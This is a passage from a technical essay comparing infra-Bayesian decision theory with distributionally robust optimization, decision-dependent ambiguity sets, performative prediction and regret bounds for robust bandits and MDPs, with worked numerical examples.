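lowest expected reward = E_Q[f] − ε · L

The robust decision maker therefore maximises the average reward on the data minus a penalty for steepness. Suppose a second decision has the reward 2.2 − 2|z|. Its average on the data is −1.8, which is better than the first decision's −2. But its reward is twice as steep, so its worst case is −2.8, and the robust decision maker chooses the first decision.

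Statisticians call such penalties *regularisation* and add them to prevent overfitting. The option with the best average on a small sample is often ahead partly by luck, and steep rewards are more sensitive to small errors in the data. For example, suppose a forecaster predicts a number by multiplying each of several inputs by a coefficient and adding the results, and the reward is minus the absolute error. If the distance between two observations is the largest difference in any of their numbers, then L is 1 plus the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The robust forecaster therefore minimises the average error plus ε times that sum, which is the penalty in the *lasso*, a standard regression method.

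Other sets lead to other penalties. For a small χ² set, the lowest expected reward is the average minus √(ε · variance), so the penalty grows with the variance. In the table, the variance is 2/3 and the penalty is √(0.375 · 2/3) = 0.5. If the set instead lets each observation move by at most ε, the result is adversarial training, which trains a neural network on the worst small changes to its training examples.

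### What the data guarantee

A statistician can choose the radius so that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution with a given confidence. With that confidence, the worst-case values are guaranteed for all decisions at once, including the one that looked best on the data. For N independent observations of a number between 0 and 1, the Wasserstein distance between the empirical and the true distribution is at most

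√(log(2/η)/(2N))

with probability at least 1 − η. At 95% confidence, the radius is 0.136 for 100 observations and 0.0136 for 10,000. As the set shrinks, the robust decision approaches the best one for the true distribution. Three observations between 0 and 4 would need a radius of 3.1 by this formula, and that set excludes nothing, so the radius of 0.5 in the example carries no such guarantee.

This approach is very cautious when there are many uncertain quantities. In d > 2 dimensions, the radius shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as much data. But a decision can be good even if the set doesn't contain the true distribution. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Jose Blanchet and Alexander Shapiro found that the penalty is of the same order as the sampling error if the radius shrinks like N^(−1/2). The penalty becomes negligible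 if the radius shrinks faster and dominates if it shrinks more slowly.

These guarantees assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, which will also generate future observations. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) describes the aim as protection against sampling error. Gelb's coin violates the assumption because its runs double in length. After 1,023 tosses, exactly a third have been heads, and the formula puts the probability of heads between 0.29 and 0.38 with 95% confidence, but the next 1,024 tosses are all heads.

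### Sets that do not shrink

In infra-Bayesianism, the set expresses a regularity in the world and leaves other things open. Kosoy and Pathak study hypotheses that require the average outcome of each action to satisfy certain linear equations. For example, a hypothesis might require the average outputs of two machines to add up to the fuel the agent supplies, whatever the split between them. This is a moment set with no centre or radius, and nature may choose a different split every day. After a thousand days of equal splits, the set still contains the unequal ones, whereas a Wasserstein ball around the data would have shrunk around the equal split.

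Which is better depends on whether the split is stable. If it is, an agent with only this hypothesis is needlessly cautious, although an agent could also give some prior weight to the narrower hypothesis of an equal split. If the split can change, the ball protects against the wrong thing. This contrast applies to data-driven balls, not to all of distributionally robust optimization, since Scarf's set also describes a regularity and does not shrink.

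Much of the mathematics also applies to crisp infradistributions. If the outcome space is compact, the closed convex hull of any ambiguity set defines a crisp infradistribution, and the dual formulas compute its lower expectations of continuous rewards. For a prior over several hypotheses, one can replace each hypothesis's minimum with its dual and maximise jointly over the decision and all the dual variables. In an infra-MDP whose credal sets are φ-divergence balls, the two-variable dual can replace the minimisation over the credal set at each step of the Bellman recursion.

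On the real line, χ² and relative entropy balls satisfy Appel and Kosoy's compactness condition, as do Wasserstein balls if Q has a finite mean. Contamination sets violate it because their distributions can place a fixed share of the probability arbitrarily far away. Their theory also requires bounded rewards, so −|z| would have to be cut off at some large loss. The penalty formula then gives a lower bound on the worst case.

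For general infradistributions, the formulas must also allow for the masses and constants of the a-measures. One important case is already solved. If nature can choose any P but must pay the φ-divergence from Q, and φ grows faster than linearly, then under mild conditions

min over P of [E_P[f] + D(P, Q)] = max over τ of [τ − E_Q[φ*(τ − f)]]

which gives the value of a C-additive infradistribution by a search over one number.

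The confidence guarantees do not carry over to infra-Bayesianism, because an infra-Bayesian hypothesis lets nature choose each distribution in response to the history. Fast computation carries over only in part. For Kosoy and Pathak's hypotheses, the worst case of an action is easy to find because the reward is linear in the outcome, so nature only has to choose a mean. They also give a polynomial-time learning algorithm, but prove that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard.

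The dual formulas also assume that the decision x does not affect the ambiguity set. If the prescribed expectations m depend on x, the term λ·m(x) multiplies the unknown λ by a function of the unknown x, so the joint maximisation may no longer be concave.

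## Had anyone let the set of distributions depend on the chosen policy?

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns a separate set of distributions to each policy, unlike most ambiguity sets in distributionally robust optimization. The founding texts call this map a *belief function* (unrelated to the belief functions of Dempster and Shafer), and later texts call it a *causal law* when it comes from a set of environments. Economists, operations researchers and machine-learning researchers have also let choices change the distribution.

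### From sets of environments to a map

An *environment* gives the probability of each possible next observation after any sequence of actions and observations. The simplest infra-Bayesian hypothesis would be a set of environments, but Diffractor and Vanessa point out that such sets contain redundant information. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons and then sees a red or a green light. In the first environment the light is always red, and in the second it is always green. In a third, the left button turns it red and the right button turns it green. Adding the third environment to a set that contains the other two changes nothing, because an agent that presses left sees what the first environment would have shown, and one that presses right sees what the second would have shown. *Belief functions and decision theory* calls the third a "chameleon environment".

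The map removes this redundancy. It assigns each policy π a set Θ(π), the closed convex hull of the distributions over histories that π produces in the environments. The agent applies the maximin rule to these sets.

The set of environments gives the same Θ with or without the chameleon. If Θ satisfies a condition called *causality*, one can recover from it the largest closed convex set of environments that produces it, chameleons included. Causality requires every distribution in Θ(π) to come from some environment whose distribution under every other policy π′ lies in Θ(π′).

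An environment responds only to what the agent has done so far. If the map Θ violates causality, Θ(π) can depend on all of π, including what the agent would do after observations it never makes, so the hypothesis can describe a world in which somebody predicts the agent.

### Nirvana

In *Newcomb's problem*, Omega predicts an agent's choice and then offers the agent two closed boxes. Box A contains 1. Box B contains 100 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only B, and nothing if Omega predicted that the agent would take both. If Omega is always right, taking only B earns 100 and taking both earns 1.

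Given a set of two ordinary environments, one with B full and one with B empty, the agent wrongly takes both boxes, because taking only B has a worst case of 0 and taking both has a worst case of 1. To fix this, Diffractor and Vanessa write a prediction into each environment and add an imaginary state, *Nirvana*, which gives infinite or maximal reward. The agent enters Nirvana as soon as it acts against the prediction.

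| Omega's prediction | Agent takes only B | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Only B | 100 | Nirvana (instead of 101) |
| Both | Nirvana (instead of 0) | 1 |
| Worst case | 100 | 1 |

Murphy moves after seeing the policy, so he always avoids Nirvana. In the worst case, the prediction is therefore correct, and the agent takes only B. Neither environment takes the agent's policy as an input, so the dependence on the policy comes entirely from Murphy moving second.

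The agent does not expect to reach Nirvana. Kosoy argued on AXRP that the assumption is consistent with everything the agent will observe, because a good predictor never makes a false prediction. She also described a version without infinite reward, in which a false prediction leads to an empty set of next states, representing a contradiction. The minimum over an empty set is infinite. That version seems less arbitrary, but both assume that the predictor is accurate. If Omega were often wrong, the hypothesis would be false and its guarantee of 100 would fail.

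Infinite reward works whenever a false prediction has any chance of being exposed. But it complicates updating, because an infinite reward in an excluded branch would make an a-measure's constant infinite, so the update has to discard such measures first. The alternative, a reward of 1 at every later step, is mathematically neater but can fail if the test of the prediction is very improbable or far in the future.

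Nirvana can represent only hypotheses that satisfy *pseudocausality*: if a distribution in Θ(π) gives positive probability only to histories that another policy π′ could also have produced, it must belong to Θ(π′) too. A transparent box B violates this condition if Omega fills it only when it predicts that the agent would take only B on seeing it full. Omega can wrongly predict that the agent would take both boxes and leave B empty, and the agent then never sees B full, so it can't show that the prediction was wrong. An agent that would take only B if it were full, and both boxes otherwise, is therefore guaranteed 1 instead of 100.

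A small error rate restores the guarantee. Suppose that 1% of the time, Omega does the opposite of what its rule requires with the box. After a wrong prediction, the agent has a 1% chance of seeing a full box and reaching Nirvana. If Nirvana is worth at least 9,802, Murphy prefers the correct prediction, and the agent is guaranteed 99.01. Kosoy tentatively suggested that pseudocausality might be a reasonable standard of fairness for decision problems, since it only rules out penalties for what an agent would do in situations that have no chance of arising.

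Nirvana is optional for hypotheses that satisfy pseudocausality. Appel and Kosoy prove that adding Nirvana to such a hypothesis, and then deleting every measure that gives it positive probability, returns the original hypothesis. One can therefore write Θ directly, so that taking only B yields 100 with certainty and taking both yields 1 with certainty.

They also start from a set of environments that depend on the policy, and put the distributions these produce under π into Θ(π). The resulting hypothesis has the same best policies as the original set. With a single such environment, it reproduces *updateless decision theory*, which picks the policy with the highest expected reward before any observation. The match in best policies follows almost directly from the construction. It is harder to show that Θ meets the theory's other conditions, including continuity, which requires that changes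 to the policy in the distant future have little effect now. Continuity allows an Omega that fills the box if it predicts that the agent will take only B for the next hundred rounds, but rules out one that requires the agent to do so forever. This condition ensures that a best policy exists.

### Choosing among one's own probabilities

In 1961 the economist Jacques Drèze dropped the usual assumption that an act has no influence on which state occurs. He developed the resulting theory in a 1987 essay, "Decision Theory with Moral Hazard and State-Dependent Preferences". *Moral hazard* is the insurers' term for customers who take less care once they have insurance. Leaving aside the possibility that utility depends on the state, Drèze's decision maker values an act f at

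max over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

where C contains the distributions that the person can bring about through effort that nobody else observes. The person first receives the act, such as an insurance contract, then chooses the effort, and then the state occurs.

For example, suppose a student can make the chance of passing an exam anything from 0.2 to 0.9. The student can then win a bet on passing with probability 0.9, or a bet on failing with probability 0.8. If a fair coin decides which bet the student holds, the student wants to see the result before studying, because the chance of winning is then 0.85 on average, compared with 0.5 if the coin is tossed after the exam. Unlike Anscombe and Aumann's axioms, Drèze's don't require indifference to this timing.

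Drèze's formula is Gilboa and Schmeidler's with a maximum in place of the minimum, because the person, rather than nature, chooses the distribution. In infra-Bayesianism, the agent chooses the policy, and hence the set of distributions, and Murphy chooses a distribution from that set. If every Θ(π) has only one member, the agent is choosing among distributions it can bring about, as in Drèze's theory. But Drèze's set represents preferences among acts, whereas the infra-Bayesian map from policies to sets is a hypothesis about the world.

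### Decisions that change demand

Operations researchers call uncertainty *endogenous* if it depends on the decision. Luo and Mehrotra (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, trace such stochastic programmes to a 1998 paper by Jonsbråten and colleagues. In one later application, planners invest in a transport network to make its links less likely to fail in a disaster. The planners decide first, the outcome is then drawn from the distribution their decision produced, and the solution is the decision with the highest expected reward.

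Luo and Mehrotra replace this distribution with a set. In terms of rewards, their problem is

max over decisions x of min over P in 𝒫(x) of E_P[f(x, z)]

where nature picks P after seeing x. The order of moves and the solution concept are the same as in infra-Bayesianism. They generalise five types of ambiguity set, including moment, Wasserstein and φ-divergence sets, by letting the bounds or radii depend on x. The dual formulas still work for each fixed x, but finding the best x usually needs global optimization.

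Scarf's newsvendor, who pays 1 for each paper, shows why the dependence matters. Suppose the vendor can charge any price p up to 8, and mean demand is 200 − 20p, with a standard deviation of 20. With Scarf's best order for each price, the worst-case expected profit is

(p − 1)(200 − 20p) − 20√(p − 1)

This is highest, at about 363, when the vendor charges 5.40 and orders 108 papers. A vendor who has always charged 5 and assumes mean demand will stay at 100 would raise the price to 8, order 123 papers and count on an expected profit of at least 647. But mean demand at that price is only 40, so the expected profit is at most 8 · 40 − 123 = 197.

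Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, measured this effect in problems where the demand for each of several products depends on the prices of all of them. Decision-dependent sets reduced the disappointment after the decision by up to 65% compared with fixed ambiguity sets. On medium and large instances, the computation took between 2 and 25 times as long. They also distinguish a second kind of endogenous uncertainty, in which decisions affect when the planner learns something. For example, building an oil platform reveals the size of the field. Infra-Bayesianism can represent this without any special device, because observations in an ordinary environment already depend on the agent's actions.

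### Predictions that change what they predict

A navigation app can slow traffic on a road by sending every driver down it. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general model of such effects in *Performative Prediction* (2020). An institution deploys a predictive model with parameters θ, and the population responds with data from a distribution D(θ). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) compares this to a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds.

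The field uses two solution concepts. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data it would itself produce. It is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data produced by deploying it. Retraining on the latest data finds a stable model under suitable smoothness conditions, but finding an optimal one usually requires exploring how the population responds to many models.

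The optimal policy can be far from the stable one. Suppose a seller offers a quantity q between 0 and 1, and the average price is 1 − q. Expected revenue is q(1 − q), so the optimal quantity is 0.5, where expected revenue is 0.25. A seller who takes the current price distribution as given will sell as much as possible whenever the average price is above 0. The only stable quantity is therefore 1, where expected revenue is 0.

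Newcomb's problem has the same structure. If the contents of the boxes stay fixed, taking both always earns 1 more than taking only B, so taking both is the only stable policy, even though taking only B is optimal. *Causal decision theory* takes the contents as given, so it recommends the stable policy. An infra-Bayesian agent looks for the optimal one, because it evaluates each policy with that policy's own set of distributions.

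Xue and Sun's *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) allows for errors in the assumed map D. Nature may replace D with any map whose distribution for each θ has relative entropy at most ρ from D(θ), and the institution chooses the model with the best worst case. The seller's problem is a version of one of the paper's examples. If the price is normally distributed with variance 1 and ρ is 0.02, nature can lower the average price by 0.2. The robust seller offers 0.4 instead of 0.5, which lowers expected revenue under the assumed map from 0.25 to 0.24 but raises the worst case from 0.15 to 0.16.

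Xue and Sun's collection of maps is redundant in the same way as a set of environments. Nature moves after the institution deploys θ, so only a map's value at θ matters. The collection therefore reduces to a single map that assigns each model a set of distributions, which is the form of an infra-Bayesian hypothesis. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) starts with such a map, which assigns each model a Wasserstein ball around the data observed after its deployment.

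### How new is the map?

| Theory | What depends on the choice | Order of moves | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drèze | The distribution over states, through effort | Act, then effort, then chance | Highest expected utility |
| Stochastic programming with endogenous uncertainty | One distribution for each decision | Decision, then chance | Highest expected reward |
| Luo and Mehrotra | A set of distributions for each decision | Decision, then nature, then chance | Highest worst-case expected reward |
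| Performative prediction | One distribution of data for each model | Model, then population | Optimal or stable model |
| Xue and Sun | A set of distributions of data for each model | Model, then nature, then population | Highest worst-case expected reward |
| Infra-Bayesianism | A set of distributions over histories for each policy | Policy, then Murphy, then chance | Highest worst-case expected reward |

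The infra-Bayesian map is not new for credal sets and a finite number of steps, actions and observations. Treating each policy as a decision and each history as a possible outcome turns the agent's problem into one that Luo and Mehrotra published two years before the founding infra-Bayesian texts. The translation is of little practical use, because with two actions, two observations and ten steps, an agent has 2^1023 deterministic policies to choose from.

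The conditions on the map appear to be new. Luo and Mehrotra allow the sets for two different decisions to be completely unrelated, but causality and pseudocausality connect the sets of different policies through the histories those policies share. These conditions also determine whether ordinary environments can produce the map, with or without Nirvana. A newsvendor's price has no such structure, because customers respond to the price they see and not to what the vendor would have charged otherwise. The other models also have no counterpart to the Nirvana device and directly specify how the distribution depends on the choice.

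Performative prediction comes closest to Omega, since people can respond to a whole decision rule, including the parts that nobody triggers. Suppose a bank would lend to anyone with savings, but its customers save only if they expect to get a loan. If they wrongly expect a refusal, nobody saves, so the bank never has a chance to prove them wrong. This is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem again. A distribution map or a belief function that violates pseudocausality can describe customers who understand the bank's rule correctly, but a set of ordinary environments with Nirvana cannot.

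## Is learning an unknown set of distributions new?

Scarf's newsvendor and the planner in a robust MDP know from the start which distributions nature can choose from. An infra-Bayesian learner has to learn this set from experience, while nature keeps choosing from it. The simplest model of this task is the *robust bandit*, which Kosoy introduced as the "imprecise" bandit.

### The robust bandit

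In an ordinary *bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, called *arms*. Each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. In a robust bandit, each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set.

The learner knows a class of hypotheses and the reward r(x, y) for every arm x and outcome y. Each hypothesis h assigns every arm x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an arm x, nature picks any distribution in the true hypothesis's set for x, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution. Nature's choices may depend on all past events and need never settle into a pattern.

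Kosoy's example is a city that sets its traffic lights every morning and measures the day's traffic. The residents of one district drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. A hypothesis fixes the average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road, but not how the leisure trips divide between the two routes, which may depend on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. The reward is minus the total waiting time at red lights. In the worst case, all the leisure traffic takes the route with the longer waits, so timing both crossings alike is optimal. The city still has to learn the two averages, because they determine how long each light should stay green.

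### What should the learner compete with?

The best guarantee under a hypothesis h is

V_h = max over arms x of min over P in h(x) of E_P[r(x, y)]

*Maximin regret* is T · V_h minus the learner's expected total reward, where h is the true hypothesis. A learner succeeds if this regret grows more slowly than T under every hypothesis in the class, whatever nature does. Its expected average reward is then at least V_h in the long run.

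Suppose the left arm yields 0.4 on average, and the true hypothesis allows the right arm's average to be anything from 0.3 to 1. The best guaranteed average is 0.4, which the learner gets by always picking the left arm. A learner that does this has no maximin regret, even if the right arm in fact yields 0.9 in every round. Its *regret in hindsight*, which compares it with the best single arm given what nature actually did, is then 0.5 a round. *Agnostic* guarantees extend this second comparison. Under such a guarantee, the learner does nearly as well as the best strategy in some class, in any environment.

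Maximin regret is more demanding if the class of hypotheses is rich. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that a learner with low regret under all of them earns about as much as the most favourable hypothesis guarantees. If the class also contains the hypothesis that the right arm yields exactly 0.9 on average, the learner in the example has to earn close to 0.9.

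With only a few arms, there is no need for the weaker standard. The best arm in hindsight earns at least as much as the arm with the best guarantee would have earned, so any bound on regret in hindsight also bounds maximin regret. As Kosoy and Pathak note, a standard algorithm called Exp3 therefore solves robust bandits with n arms, with regret of order √(nT). (This bound and those below leave out logarithmic factors.)

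The weaker standard matters when there are very many arms, or when each round is a long sequence of decisions. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that plays episodes of H steps against an opponent whose actions it cannot see. In the hardest case, the opponent sets a combination lock with H binary digits. It scrambles the states at every step, so right and wrong digits look the same and only the final reward is informative. The agent can do little better than try all 2^H combinations. With 30 steps, its regret in hindsight grows linearly for about a billion episodes. Measuring regret against the worst-case value avoids this problem, because the opponent could change the combination every episode, so no policy can guarantee opening the lock. Appel and Kosoy cite this result as their reason for using maximin regret.

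### What a prior over credal sets does

An infra-Bayesian agent with a prior only has to follow the ordinary maximin rule and does not need a separate learning procedure. Nature chooses separately within each hypothesis, so the weighted sum of worst cases is a worst case over one combined credal set, as in the earlier comparison with Gamma-minimax.

For example, suppose an agent presses one of two buttons in each of ten rounds and earns 1 whenever the button works. One hypothesis is that the left button always works, and the other is that the right one does. Neither hypothesis restricts how the other button behaves, and each has weight 1/2. Always pressing left is worth (10 + 0)/2 = 5. Pressing left until it fails and then switching to right is worth (10 + 9)/2 = 9.5, because at most one press fails under the second hypothesis. No deterministic plan is worth more, so the best one involves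 learning.

By the same reasoning, if any algorithm has a regret bound that grows more slowly than T, the infra-Bayesian agent can learn the class too, as long as each hypothesis has positive weight. Suppose some algorithm has a maximin regret of at most R under every hypothesis. The agent's policy maximises the weighted sum of worst cases, so its weighted average regret is also at most R. Worst-case regret is never negative, because nature can always limit the learner to V_h a round. The agent's regret under a hypothesis with weight w is therefore at most R/w. With a weight of 0.01, this is 100R, which still grows more slowly than T if R does.

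### Learning about a set before 2020

Economists already had a model of learning about a set of distributions. In "Learning Under Ambiguity" (2007), Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider describe an agent whose observations depend on a fixed unknown parameter and on other influences that change from one observation to the next. For each value of the parameter, a set of distributions describes the changing influences. The agent keeps only the explanations that make the data at least α times as probable as the best explanation does.

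Suppose the agent draws a ball from a new urn every day. The share of black balls is always within 0.1 of a fixed number, which is either 0.3 or 0.7, and the agent has no prior weights for the two. After seven black balls and three white ones, the best explanation with 0.3 gives each black ball a probability of 0.4 and each white ball 0.8, so the data have a probability of 0.0008. The best explanation with 0.7 gives them 0.0134, sixteen times as much. If α is 0.1, the agent drops 0.3. It now believes the probability that the next ball is black is between 0.6 and 0.8, and further data will not narrow this range.

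This agent learns which credal set is right, as an infra-Bayesian learner does. But its acts do not affect what it observes, so it has no need to explore, and the theory gives no regret bound.

*Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) likewise leaves out actions. Its learner builds a credal set from several training sets, each from a different source, and assumes that the distribution of future data lies in that set. The paper then bounds the error of the resulting predictor, generalising standard results for a single distribution. The bounds depend on that assumption, which one of the paper's methods for building the credal set makes doubtful. The method sets the lower probability of each value to its smallest positive frequency in any training set. In the paper's example, one training set contains three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the other contains six 5s and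 two 6s. The value 4 gets a lower probability of 1/3, so the credal set excludes the frequencies of the second training set, which has no 4s. In a robust bandit, by contrast, the learner starts with a set of hypotheses, which the data can then refute.

Computer scientists had studied agents that both act and learn against an opponent. In 2002 Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published R-max, an algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with unknown transitions. It assumes that anything the agent has not tried often enough yields the highest possible reward, so the agent either does well or learns something. Tian and colleagues list that paper among earlier works that compared a learner's performance with the worst-case value of the game. R-max requires observations of the opponent's actions, but an agent in an ambiguous world cannot observe which distribution nature picked.

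Shiau Hong Lim, Huan Xu and Shie Mannor came closer in 2013 with a learner for robust MDPs. In some states, an action leads to the next state with fixed but unknown probabilities, while in others nature picks the probabilities from a known set. The agent does not know which states are which, so it tests whether the observed transitions look like draws from one distribution and plans for the worst case where they do not. Appel and Kosoy call this a very narrow special case of their framework, since each set is either a single distribution or known in advance. They are right, but the 2013 paper already combines an adversarial nature, an unknown assignment of sets to actions, and a comparison with the best worst-case policy.

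According to Appel and Kosoy, other work on robust reinforcement learning usually takes the credal sets to be balls around a *nominal model*, such as a simulator, and trains the agent on data from that model. This helps prepare a robot in simulation for the real world, but the agent learns only the centre of each ball, and someone else supplies the radius. The agent also gets no data about states that the nominal model never reaches, even if the worst case leads there. Learning online does not fix this if the agent still explores only the nominal model.

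### Infinitely many arms

Kosoy's 2024 results concern robust bandits that may have infinitely many arms. The hypotheses are *linear*, meaning that for each arm, the average outcome must satisfy linear equations whose coefficients depend on Z unknown parameters. In the traffic example, the parameters describe the average volume of the two kinds of traffic.

Her algorithm keeps every hypothesis that the data have not ruled out, optimistically selects the one with the highest worst-case guarantee V_h, and repeatedly plays that hypothesis's best arm. If the average outcome fits the hypothesis, the learner has received about the guaranteed reward, which is at least as high as the true hypothesis's guarantee. If it does not fit, the learner can rule out a large part of the remaining hypotheses. This can happen only a limited number of times, so regret is of order Z²√T.

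The bound also depends on the angle at which the equations cut the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. If the angle is shallow, a tiny error in the equations can move the worst permitted outcome a long way. Kosoy proves lower bounds showing that no algorithm can avoid this dependence altogether. When the best arms are clearly separated from the rest, in a sense she defines, her algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of T. This holds even for some repeated matrix games, for which the earlier bounds were of order √T.

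The comparison with a worst-case value comes from the literature on games, and optimism comes from ordinary bandits. The setting is new. Earlier methods for infinitely many arms required the reward to vary regularly with the arm, but here only the credal set has to. For example, drivers may change their habits abruptly when a red light becomes slightly longer, as long as their average behaviour still satisfies the equations.

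### How hard is a class of hypotheses?

Appel and Kosoy extended these results to a general theory. They build on the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary models, in which each action has a single distribution of outcomes. The learner starts with a prediction for each action and chooses its action at random with probabilities p. The coefficient measures how much regret it risks under hypotheses that its actions would hardly distinguish from the prediction:

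min over p of max over h of [V_h − expected reward under the prediction], where h must be within ε of the prediction on average over p

If the coefficient is small, the learner can always find actions that either earn enough or reveal which hypotheses are wrong.

For credal sets, the distance has to be one-directional, so that a prediction is close to a hypothesis if it is close to at least one distribution in the hypothesis's set. A predicted average of 0.9 does not count against the hypothesis that the average lies between 0.3 and 1, even though most of that set is far from 0.9. Appel and Kosoy also soften the cut-off at ε, so a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance can still keep half its weight.

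They prove that regret is at most about 2T times the coefficient, plus the prediction errors. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the prediction errors grow more slowly than some power of T below 1, then regret also grows more slowly than some power of T below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a rate. There is a gap between these results. For a coefficient of order √ε, the upper bound is of order T^(3/4) even when the prediction errors are small, while the lower bound is only about √T.

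The predictions come from an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some initial wealth, who bets against the market's prediction when it lies outside the hypothesis's set. The algorithm sets the predictions so that no outcome can increase the bettors' total wealth. A bettor with a true hypothesis would keep winning if the predictions stayed wrong, but no bettor's wealth can exceed that total. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total squared error relative to the true hypothesis therefore stays below 12.2 with 99% probability, for any number of rounds.

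A prediction can be accurate in this sense and still overestimate rewards. Suppose that under the true hypothesis an arm yields at least 0.7, that the arm actually yields 0.8, and that the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis but too high. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. This bettor is unnecessary for ordinary models, because an accurate prediction of a single distribution cannot overestimate its rewards by much.

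For linear robust bandits, the theory lowers the dependence on the number of parameters from Z² to Z, the same as in ordinary linear bandits. The general framework and the betting method for credal sets are new, but the coefficient and the idea of predicting with a market have predecessors.

### Episodes, and what nature sees

Appel and Kosoy also apply the theory to robust MDPs with episodes of H steps, S states and A actions. If the rewards in an episode total at most 1, their bound on regret after T episodes is of order H√(S³AT). They present this as an improvement for large T on Tian and colleagues' bound, which grows with T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions.

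The two results also use different benchmarks. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains why Appel and Kosoy's bound does not directly apply to Tian and colleagues' game. In the game, both sides move at once, whereas in Appel and Kosoy's robust MDPs nature sees the agent's action first. On the machine with one working button, an agent that tosses a coin can guarantee an average of 1/2 per press if both sides move at once. If nature sees the choice first, the guarantee is 0, so an agent that always presses left and always loses has no regret.

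The reverse translation works better. A nature that sees the action is equivalent to one that commits to a list of responses, one for each possible action. There may be a huge number of such lists, but the bounds of Tian and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues do not depend on how many choices the opponent has. These bounds should therefore carry over to robust MDPs with known rewards and credal sets with finitely many corners, provided nature does not react to earlier events in the same episode, whereas Appel and Kosoy allow it to.

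| | Nature's choice | Order of regret | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Made without seeing the action | H(SA)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | Yes |
| Appel and Kosoy | Made after seeing the action | H · S^(3/2) · √(AT) | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Made without seeing the action | H^(3/2) · S · √(AT) | No |

The table assumes that the rewards in an episode add up to at most 1 and that T is large. S is the number of states at each step.

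Tian and colleagues run a separate bandit algorithm in each state. Each algorithm's reward is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state, so the agent never has to know what the opponent did. Liu and colleagues show why such methods have trouble improving on T^(2/3). Suppose a state yields 1 on each of its first 990,000 visits, and then the opponent changes tactics and the state yields 0 on the next 10,000. The average never falls below 0.99, so the agent overestimates its rewards by nearly 10,000 in total, and 10,000 is the 2/3 power of the million visits. Giving recent visits more weight makes the estimates adjust sooner after a change but also makes them noisier.

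Their own algorithm achieves a √T rate by comparing guesses that each assign a value to every state. The number of guesses grows exponentially with the number of states. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the same rate is an open problem.

Liu and colleagues also use a more demanding benchmark, which limits the opponent to the ways of playing it actually used in each state. If the opponent never changes its policy, regret against this benchmark is regret in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy's result implies something similar, because their class contains every robust MDP of the given size, including the narrowest one that covers everything nature would do. The learner has low regret under that hypothesis too, so if nature always uses the same transition probabilities, the learner approaches the best policy for them.

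### Learning in polynomial time

The results by Kosoy and by Appel and Kosoy don't cover how much computation a learner needs. In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak gave the first polynomial-time learner for a class of linear robust bandits with infinitely many arms. The arms and the outcomes each form a ball in a space of any finite dimension, and the reward is linear in both.

Their learner does not try to identify all the equations of the true hypothesis. It only keeps track of the combinations of arm and average outcome that it has seen. The score of an arm x is

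min over outcomes y of [r(x, y) + λ · p(x, y)]

where p(x, y) is large if the combination of x and y is unlike anything in the record. The penalty makes the learner optimistic, because it discounts bad outcomes for which there is no evidence. The learner plays the arm with the highest score. If the average outcome looks familiar, the reward is close to the best guarantee. If it looks too unfamiliar, the learner adds it to the record and chooses again. Each addition at least doubles a measure of how much the record covers, so the number of additions grows only with log T. With λ close to √T, regret is of order √T. No algorithm can improve on this rate, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case.

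Finding the arm with the highest score means maximising a minimum. Duality turns this into a single quadratic problem with six constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. A known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time. Kosoy and Pathak's earlier method had regret of order T^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement to √T.

The fast algorithm relies on the set of outcomes being a ball. If the outcomes form a *simplex*, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is NP-hard. Kosoy and Pathak prove this using the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast learner would also give a fast way to find the best arm, because one could simulate nature under the known hypothesis, let the learner play, and take its arm from a random round.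 This is a serious limitation for infra-Bayesianism, because the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. The fast algorithm therefore does not, in general, cover linear constraints on such probabilities.

Learning is also NP-hard if the outcomes form a ball but the arms form a cube, or if the equations depend on the arm, the outcome and the unknown parameters in a slightly more complicated way. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning the hypothesis is hard, so a fast planner does not guarantee fast learning.

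## Is the worst case the right thing to maximise?

A learner that succeeds on a robust bandit gets at least the best worst-case value that the true hypothesis allows. Critics of the maximin rule doubt that this value is worth maximising, because it depends on only one distribution in the credal set.

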